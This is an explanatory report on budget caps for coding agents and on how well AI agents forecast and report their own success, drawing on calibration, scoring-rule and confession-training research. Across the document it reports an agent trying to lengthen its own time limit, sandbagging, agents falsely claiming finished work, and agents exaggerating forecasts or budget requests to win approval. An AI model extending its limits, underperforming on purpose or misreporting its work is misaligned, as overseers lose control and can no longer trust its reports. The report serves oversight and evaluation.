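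All this favours hard caps, which stop a run even if the agent misjudges its resource use or ignores the number in its prompt. But if a coding agent can edit the program that enforces its cap, the cap is in practice only advisory. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, had tried to lengthen its own time limit. Docker's agent tool keeps the budget in a configuration file, so a company using it shouldn't give the agent permission to write to that file.

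### Deciding what to disclose

Once software enforces the cap, the company can tell the agent its limit purely to improve pacing. This is most likely to help when the agent has many steps left to allocate and the limit is in units it can count, such as tool calls. It helps less when the cap allows only one or two attempts, or when the platform pauses the run and keeps its files so someone can continue it later.

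The company could also wait to mention the budget until the agent has spent, for example, 80% of it, and then tell the agent to run the tests and write down what it has found. This would hide the number during the early rounds, when seeing it might make the agent hurry or treat the budget as a target. But the experiments described here didn't test a late warning, and it could cause the same shortcuts that Cognition saw near the end of the context window.

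A company can test how its own agent responds to the budget message by adding it to randomly chosen repairs and adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the rest. If about 80% of repairs succeed, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 repairs in each group, or twenty nights at 100 repairs a night. If a successful repair is worth $20, that difference is worth $1 per repair, nearly half the average cost of $2.10 in the earlier example. Engineers should also read a sample of repairs from both groups without knowing which is which, because an agent that has shrunk the task can still pass its own tests.

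## Does an agent know whether it will succeed?

Even a well-paced agent wastes money on repairs it can't complete. If it could identify those repairs beforehand, the company could leave them to engineers. Accurate forecasts during a run could show when to stop, and forecasts afterwards could show which repairs need careful review. Researchers have tested forecasts before, during and after runs, but the most thorough tests used models that newer ones have since replaced.

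### Before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families 1,140 short Python tasks. For each task, they asked the model for its chance of success in a single attempt, warning it that failure would be a very serious mistake, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

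Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success. The exception was the Claude family, where more capable models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Even so, most Claude models were worse at this than several GPT and Llama models.

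Repairs to a large program are harder to judge than short functions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 100 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, which require changes to 107 lines across four files on average. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it. The average forecast was 70% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27%. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 99%, but it succeeded on only 22%. Because nearly all of its forecasts were 99%, the company can't use them to choose between repairs.

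A single attempt is a noisy measure of a model's chance of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) therefore ran each model 32 times on each command-line task. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its chance of success by an average of 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, the models' forecasts were lower, but their success rates fell more. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

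An agent's overconfidence can help its principal detect sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance on tests described earlier. To sandbag, an agent has to know which tasks it would otherwise solve. If it aims for a score of 50% but overrates itself, it also fails some tasks it meant to solve and ends up below its target. Barkan and colleagues expect this shortfall to be large enough to detect in the models they tested.

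### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave the models a reason to be selective. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers showed each model the results of its earlier contracts and told it to treat a failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. They repeated this with 512 different sequences.

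The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, although they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed close to zero.

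A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better. Suppose it accepts a contract only if it estimates at least an 85% chance of success, and after a few failures it lowers every forecast by 5 points.

| How the contract looks | Model can do it | Model can't do it | First forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 25 | 95% | 90% |
| Harder | 10 | 25 | 88% | 83% |

At first the model accepts all 100 contracts, earns $50 and loses $50. Later it accepts only the 65 that look easy, earns $40 and loses $25, for a profit of $15. Its ranking of the contracts hasn't changed, so the AUROC is 0.65 both times. The model is still overconfident, giving itself an average chance of success of about 88% when it can do only half of the contracts.

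Accepting fewer contracts helps only because this ranking was better than chance from the start. If the model declined contracts at random, half of those it accepted would still fail, and it would still earn nothing.

The models' actual decisions closely followed a threshold of this kind. Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were roughly rational given the models' forecasts, and that the problem was overconfidence in the forecasts. A model that cared only about expected profit would accept any contract it thought it had more than a 50% chance of completing. All the models were risk averse and required a higher chance than that, which partly made up for their overconfidence. A model with a threshold of 85% treats losing a dollar as about 5.7 times as important as gaining one. Because so many forecasts were near the threshold, a small drop in confidence could lead a model to decline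 many more contracts.

No model fully corrected its forecasts, and all of them still gave average forecasts above 50% after seeing a record in which they failed half the time. Real repairs may also be harder to rank than these contracts, because for most models the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, which leaves out borderline cases.

### During the work

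Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better after reading the code and running some tests, as the researchers expected. They gave ten models 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at the end than after the first call at distinguishing the repairs they would complete from those they would fail. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

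The Sonnet models' confidence distinguished successes from failures best early in a run. It rose quickly on the repairs they would complete and slowly on the ones they would fail, so the gap between the two groups widened at first and then narrowed. By the later steps, confidence distinguished the two groups less well than it had at the start.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They showed a copy of the model the record of a run at three points:

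| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Average confidence fell towards the true success rate, and for Opus 4.5 it fell below it. But confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop may not reflect learning. For Opus 4.5 it fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). A company that stopped runs when the forecast dropped would have stopped good repairs about as readily as bad ones. AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Opus 4.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

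The two studies differ in several ways that might explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Kaddour's team used newer models and harder tasks. Their forecaster was also an outside reader of an unfinished run, told to look for signs of confusion, whereas Barkan's agents judged their own work as they did it.

### After the work

Once a repair is finished, the company has to decide whether to merge it or have an engineer check it first. Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy of the model to inspect the finished code and estimate the chance that it was correct. They then repeated this with instructions to search for bugs before estimating.

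| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The errors leaned towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%. Agreement between models didn't make the forecasts reliable either. Before the work began, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right for only 13% of those tasks.

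Discrimination tended to be worse after the work than before it, although the later reviewer had more information. These are the AUROC values, with the 95% confidence intervals that the paper gives:

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |
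| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |

There were only 100 tasks, and one model succeeded on just 22 of them, so nearly all of these intervals include 0.5, the value for pure guessing. The differences between columns could easily be due to chance, but the overconfidence is much too large to be explained that way.

A reviewer that searches for bugs can find a real flaw that an ordinary reviewer misses. In one repair to the Open Library website's code, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave it 25%. The repair failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost more, at 52 cents per repair instead of 23.

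To measure calibration, the researchers grouped similar estimates and averaged the gap between estimate and success rate across the groups. Bug-hunting reduced this average gap from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Opus 4.5. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, which is almost the same as subtracting a fixed number from every estimate.

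Platt scaling, a statistical correction, does that more easily. It uses past results to fit a curve that converts stated estimates into realistic probabilities. When applied to the ordinary reviews by GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the average gap to 1 point, far smaller than the gap left by bug-hunting. But it keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. Since the original estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, most of the corrected estimates must be fairly close to 35%, which makes them little more useful for choosing between repairs than the invented Agent A's constant 60%.

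Bug-hunting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's estimates by 18 points for bad repairs and 5 points for good ones, and Opus 4.5's by 16 and 8 points. Larger drops for bad repairs would be a real improvement in judgement, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

### What is known about newer models

All the models that Barkan's and Kaddour's teams studied now have successors, as does GLM-5.2. The evidence on models released since mid-2026 comes from narrower tests, none of which repeats the full comparison of forecasts made before, during and after the work.

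Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only about 10% of the problems. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. More often than not, it did give higher forecasts to the problems it settled than to the others.

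Some of this overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so picking the problems with the highest forecasts favours those the model overrated. A company that gives its agent only the repairs the agent rates most likely to succeed should also expect fewer successes than the agent forecasts.

Claude models released in 2026 may be less overconfident. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime*, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch and then estimate their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50. The newer Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

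But Opus 5 may not estimate its own performance any better. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often gave themselves scores near 80 whatever the result, which makes a model look overconfident when its work is poor and underconfident when its work is excellent. In a related test, Opus 5 scored 97% on average, but it estimated 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On the one program where both newer models did very badly, each estimated about 70% and scored below 15%.

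*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar difference between developers when models answered questions from documents. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5's figures work out at about 92% confidence and 89% accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, and about 88% and 81% when it was buried. The test did not include long tasks.

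Newer models still seem poor at judging whether work is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but was lenient, accepting 92% of the correct work and 77% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, accepting 42% of the correct work and 40% of the wrong work. Treating each verdict as a forecast gives an AUROC of 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra, where 0.5 is chance.

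*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could predict failure from the early part of other agents' runs. Neither did better than chance. A simple statistical model with the same information did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.62 (chance is 0.5).

Agents' closing messages, like their forecasts, tend to overstate success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to review every file in a set. They left some unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs the agent either falsely claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap. Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. With so few admissions, the true rate of false ones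 could still be as high as 13%. Even so, if the company's agent reports in the morning that it couldn't fix a fault, the company has good reason to believe it.

### Why the forecasts are too high

One likely cause is that a model often gives a number that suits such tasks in general and adjusts it too little for the specific task. *AgentTime* shows this for running time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast about an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked very poorly calibrated. Suvarna and colleagues found that forecasts of success drop too little on harder tasks, which fits the same explanation.

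A model may also have no special insight into its own abilities. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past behaviour to predict what they would do, but a different model given the same records predicted it better. Bai and colleagues were right that an agent has privileged access to the files it has read, but this doesn't mean it knows how well it will handle them.

A plausible repair can mislead the reviewer. Before one attempt, a copy of the model that Kaddour and colleagues tested estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't look up. After seeing finished code that used a plausible name, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the repair failed. More generally, an agent's own work is hard for it to review because it usually fixes the mistakes it notices, so those left in the finished repair are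 mostly ones it couldn't see.

Agents also treat partial checks as proof. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the false claims in its collection overstated success. In about a quarter of those, the agent inferred that a feature worked from an intermediate step or a narrow test. In one case, an agent changed a form, saw the program build without errors and reported that all changes were in place, although two other controls on the page still worked the old way.

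GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about each other's repairs as well as their own, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the pattern. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. A lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation either, since the models in the contract experiment stayed overconfident after seeing their failures.

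### Using a bad forecast to rank repairs

An overconfident agent's forecasts can still be useful if they rank repairs well, as the invented Agent B's did, but real agents rank them much less well. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before starting work had an AUROC of 0.62. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and 35% of repairs succeed overall, then about 43% of the repairs in the higher-ranked half would succeed, against 27% in the lower half. A company that could afford only 50 of its 100 repairs would get about 21 successes by using the ranking, compared with 17 or 18 by choosing at random.

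The ranking matters less when the company can afford to attempt all 100. If each attempt costs $2, a success costs about $4.70 in the higher-ranked half and $7.30 in the lower-ranked half. The ranking changes the decision only if a success is worth between those two amounts. If a success is worth $20, both halves are worth attempting. The difference between the halves is also very uncertain, since the confidence interval for that AUROC ranges from no difference to success rates of 51% and 19%.

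Ranking several attempts at the same task can help more. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, whose attempts succeeded 42% of the time on average. Qwen3.5-9B itself, the most overconfident model in their study, chose a successful attempt for 54% of tasks. GLM-5.2 did so for 65%, and a perfect judge would have done so for 85%. Most of the improvement came with the first eight attempts, but that still means running each task eight times.

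### Recognising an impossible task and stopping

Some tasks are impossible for any agent because they require something that doesn't exist. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested whether an agent that recognises that a task is impossible also stops. They altered tasks in two benchmarks, one of command-line work and one of customer service for a shop. Some altered tasks lacked a prerequisite. For example, one asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had conflicting requirements. A third group, which they called traps, looked normal until the agent had begun work. They also kept the original tasks, so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

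Most of the tests used GPT-5.5, which newer models have replaced. It identified the true obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks, but it also stopped, avoided inventing a result, and wrote the required file with the correct reason in only 26 of those. The agent knowingly carried on in fewer than the remaining 28, because in some of them it stopped but gave the wrong reason or didn't write the file.

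GPT-5.5 was better at judging whether a task was possible than the agents described above were at predicting their own success. When the researchers asked it separately for the probability that a task was possible, its AUROC was 0.89 for new command-line tasks but only 0.63 for new shop tasks. Deliberately planted obstacles may be easier to spot than the reasons an ordinary repair fails.

Chen and colleagues then used an automatic search to improve the harness without retraining the model. The agent went from handling 29 of 64 impossible command-line tasks correctly to handling 60, but the search had used these same tasks to choose the harness. On new tasks in the shop benchmark, the agent handled 8 of 32 impossible tasks correctly both before and after the search, and the number of possible tasks it completed fell from 19 to 9. When the search also rewarded completing possible tasks, the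 agent handled 10 impossible tasks correctly and completed 19 possible ones. With one run per task, the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance.

Traps were the hardest cases. The agent never stopped correctly on any of the 11 new traps in the shop benchmark, whichever of the three harnesses it used. The overnight repair agent would face a similar problem if it learned only halfway through a repair that the fault lay in another company's software. It might even write this in its notes and still keep working until it reached the $4 cap.

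## How can an agent's reports about its limits be made accurate and checked?

An agent that puts its chance of fixing the invoice fault at 90% and then fails may have been unlucky. If its forecasts are wrong night after night, there are three possible reasons. The agent may lack information, for example because nothing it has read shows that the fault is in another company's software. It may have the information but report it badly, perhaps by answering 90% to almost everything. Or it may have a reason to misreport, because its training rewarded it for getting tasks approved.

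If the agent lacks information, it has to find out more before it answers, because rewarding accuracy won't supply the missing facts. If the agent reports badly, its developer can train it to report better, or the company can correct its numbers afterwards. If the agent has a reason to misreport, the company has to remove the reason or check the report some other way.

If an agent asks for too much money, a simple experiment can help show whether it is estimating badly or deliberately misreporting. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, the company tells the agent that it will cut every request by 20%. If requests in that half are about a quarter higher than in the other half, the agent is offsetting the cut.

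### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is in. Glenn Brier proposed the first one in 1950 for weather forecasts, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). Under his rule, an agent that forecasts a probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if it succeeds and *p*² if it fails. If it believes its chance is *q*, its expected loss is

*L*(*p*) = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

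The derivative is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero at *p* = *q*, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it believes. The formula can also be written as *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the loss an honest agent expects, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. An agent that believes its chance is 60% expects to lose 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

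A rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper, but some natural rules aren't proper. If the loss were the gap between forecast and outcome, the same agent would expect to lose 0.48 by honestly reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

### Asking for a budget that suffices nine times in ten

The company also needs a cost forecast, so it might ask the agent for a budget that will be enough nine times in ten. To encourage an honest answer, it can charge the agent 90 cents for every dollar by which the budget falls short of the actual cost, and 10 cents for every dollar left over. Raising the budget by a cent then adds a tenth of a cent to the penalty on runs that fit within it and takes nine tenths of a cent off the penalty on the others. These effects balance when nine runs in ten fit, so the agent's expected penalty is lowest at that budget. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation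 of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) gives a short general proof.

Suppose the agent believes a repair will cost $1 with a probability of 50%, $2 with 30%, $4 with 15% and $8 with 5%.

| Budget it states | Chance the budget is enough | Expected penalty for falling short | Expected penalty for money left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 99¢ | 0¢ | 99¢ |
| $2 | 80% | 54¢ | 5¢ | 59¢ |
| $4 | 95% | 18¢ | 21¢ | 39¢ |
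| $8 | 100% | 0¢ | 59¢ | 59¢ |

The best answer is $4, the smallest amount that covers at least 90% of cases. A different penalty would change the best answer. Under squared error, for example, it is the mean, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains. Here the mean is $2.10, and one repair in five would cost more than that. If the agent may never finish the repair, there may be no budget that covers 90% of cases, so the company should ask separately for the chance of success.

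Kiefer warns that such rules can fail when the forecaster is risk-averse, as the models in the nine-contract experiment were. He proposes a lottery instead. The company draws a budget at random. If the draw is higher than the agent's stated budget, the agent wins a fixed prize if the repair stays within the drawn budget. If the draw is not higher, the agent wins the same prize with a probability of 90%. The agent should therefore do best by stating the budget it believes has a 90% chance of being enough. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter because it either wins the prize or gets nothing.

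### When the report also decides the budget

These guarantees assume that the agent cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster's relative owns the hall, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain even if the mayor pays for accuracy.

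An agent is in the forecaster's position if its report decides whether it may go ahead. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) calculates how far such an agent will exaggerate. In its example, the principal wants to approve only actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.09 points of Brier score. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points worsens the agent's expected Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09, so the agent will exaggerate by up to 30 points to get approval.

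| What the agent believes | Its report if the bar is 40% | Its report if the bar is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, rejected | 5%, rejected |
| 20% | 40%, approved | 20%, rejected |
| 35% | 40%, approved | 35%, rejected |
| 50% | 50%, approved | 70%, approved |
| 80% | 80%, approved | 80%, approved |

With the bar at 70%, the principal approves exactly the actions it wants to, although some reports are false. But to set the bar, it has to know how much the agent values approval, which is hard to measure for a language model. If the agent were honest, the 70% bar would reject every action between 40% and 70%. If approval were worth more than 0.36 points, agents below 40% could gain even by claiming certainty, and no bar would separate them from agents above 40%.

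Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster an amount that cancels its stake in the decision. The company could deduct 0.09 points whenever it approves a repair, so that the agent gains nothing from the approval. This also requires knowing the size of the stake.

The budget question is even easier to exploit, because asking for an extra dollar never costs the agent more than 10 cents. In the example above, an agent that values each extra dollar of budget at 6 cents would ask for $8 instead of $4. If it valued each extra dollar at more than 10 cents, it would ask for as much as the company allowed.

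A cap based on the agent's report also removes evidence needed to score that report, because when a run is stopped at the stated budget, the company can't see how much it would have used to finish. Similarly, a company that never attempts the repairs its agent expects to fail can't find out whether those forecasts were right. The company therefore has to give a few randomly chosen runs a higher cap and attempt a few of the repairs the agent would have declined.

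A coding agent can also affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this can't happen, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. An agent that believes its chance of success is 50% expects to lose 0.25 points if it says so, but loses nothing if it forecasts 0% and gives up. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

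Finally, the score must have consequences, and telling a model in its prompt that the company will calculate its Brier score doesn't create any. The developer can use the score in training, or the company can use it to choose between agents. Choosing between agents only changes which one the company uses, so improving a particular model's reports is mostly up to its developer.

### Training models to state calibrated probabilities

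Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model isn't penalized for guessing or for false confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier loss from this reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

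Ordinary training produced a model whose confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Training with the new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.50. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, the average gap fell from 26 points to 10.

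Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before answering reduced the gap only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the training. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the models trained with the new reward were still off by 21 to 25 points, about half the error of the ordinary models but too large for anyone to take the stated probabilities at face value.

The reward must include points for correct answers. With the combined reward, a model that honestly reports its chance *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², which rises as its answers improve. With the Brier loss alone, its expected score is −*q*(1 − *q*), and it can get the maximum score of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence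 calibration*, trained a model with the Brier loss alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

Tan and colleagues also doubled the weight of the Brier loss in the combined reward. An honest model then expects *q*(2*q* − 1) points, which is negative below 50%, so it should abandon any question it would probably get wrong. On questions with missing paragraphs, the model gave up mostly on the harder ones:

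| Questions | Correct with ordinary training | With Damani's reward | With the Brier loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |

A repair agent trained like this would be very well calibrated but fix fewer faults. The company would not be able to tell from the forecasts alone that the agent could have done more.

Long tasks are more complicated than single answers because the agent makes many decisions before anyone knows the outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times in a simulated household described in text. The training scored every stated probability against the final result of that attempt. The average gap between confidence and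 success fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Much of this came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8 and 16%, and only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. But it also learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. Before training, when it always chose its most likely answer, it gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, its first forecasts ranked attempts moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Its earlier reports had left out information that was available at the start, which is the second of the three problems.

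Training didn't make the agent better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In another text game, training did improve these predictions, but only in the first few steps. Similarly, Srinivasan and colleagues could partly predict which software faults were hard but not which attempts at them would fail. The facts that separate a good attempt from a bad one may not exist yet when the agent makes its forecast. If the same holds for repairs, this kind of training would help a company choose which faults to give the agent but would do little to help it decide when to stop a run.

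*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for finding evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. *DualStake* (2026) therefore trains research agents to report two confidence scores, one for the evidence and one for the answer. A coding agent could similarly report how sure it is of the cause of a fault and, separately, of the fix.

### Training models to admit failures

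Some of an agent's most useful reports are admissions, such as that a test never ran, rather than probabilities. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Joglekar described training models to write a confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that honest confessions were rewarded separately from the task, and that the confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour. The separation matters because a model that lost points on the task whenever it admitted a shortcut would learn to hide shortcuts.

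Later work has varied the method. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does its main work, so this training can't make the model worse at the task. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models also became more likely to reveal hidden aims that earlier training had given them.

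A company can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change the model's instructions. Guo and colleagues found that telling a model to report problems made deceptive reports less common when its tools failed, according to *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026). The paper itself tested whether requesting a structured record along with the ordinary answer adds anything, and found that the record mirrored the prose. An agent that omits a problem from its prose may therefore also omit it from a "known problems" box added to its report.

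Even an honest agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. The agent described earlier that declared a web form finished too early may not have noticed that the form was incomplete.

### Whether reports reflect a model's internal state

An agent might write that it is running out of ideas because its internal state resembles that of someone stuck on a problem, or because it is imitating what people write late in a long job. Research on introspection has so far had mixed results in telling these cases apart.

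One test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests it had information the records lacked. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In *Strangers to Themselves*, described earlier, the outsider predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did.

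A second test is to change a model's internal state and check whether the model reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept while the model was running. Models reported the change accurately only some of the time. Lindsey also points out that an accurate report isn't always introspective. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

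*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even this is too generous, because models seem to detect that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their internal state. In another common type of test, models could often work out the right answer from the text alone, and their performance fell almost to chance when the researchers removed that clue. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change to its internal state and where in the text it locates that change.

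It may eventually be possible to check an agent's report by examining the model's internal computation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. Some models could then describe those preferences correctly without being trained to do so. The computations behind the descriptions and the choices were more similar in these models than in models that described the preferences wrongly. This was a controlled laboratory setting, very different from a coding agent's work.

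Even when a model's report does depend on an internal state, asking for the report can disturb that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its own state on a scale has this effect.

None of these experiments tested forecasts of the resources a long task will use. The company doesn't necessarily need introspection for such a forecast, since an agent can forecast accurately if it knows how often such repairs succeed. Introspection also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an agent can faithfully report internal confidence that is misplaced.

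### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

The easiest check is to compare the agent's reports with its record on similar tasks. This adds almost no work per repair, but the record takes time to build. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes a number of outcomes proportional to 1/Δ². If about half of the repairs succeed, it takes roughly 100 outcomes to distinguish a gap of 10 percentage points between the claimed and actual success rates from chance, and roughly 400 for a gap of 5 points. The record becomes misleading when the model or the mix of repairs changes.

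Dividing the record by type of repair makes each forecast more relevant but leaves fewer cases to base it on. Suppose 80% of all repairs succeed, but the agent has failed all three times it worked on the payment module. Three failures are too few to justify a forecast of 0% for the next payment repair. The company could add ten hypothetical payment repairs to the three real ones and count eight of the ten as successful, to match the overall rate. The forecast would then be 8 out of 13, or 62%. The choice of ten is a judgement about how much payment repairs are likely to differ from other repairs.

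Trial runs work well when a job consists of many similar parts. If a company has to update 200 invoice templates at $2.10 each, it can try ten of them for $21 before it commits the other $399. The true success rate is probably below 26% if all ten fail and above 74% if all ten succeed. The company should choose the ten at random, because a trial on the easiest templates would be misleading. Trials are much less useful for a single long repair, because the early part of a run is a poor guide to how it will end.

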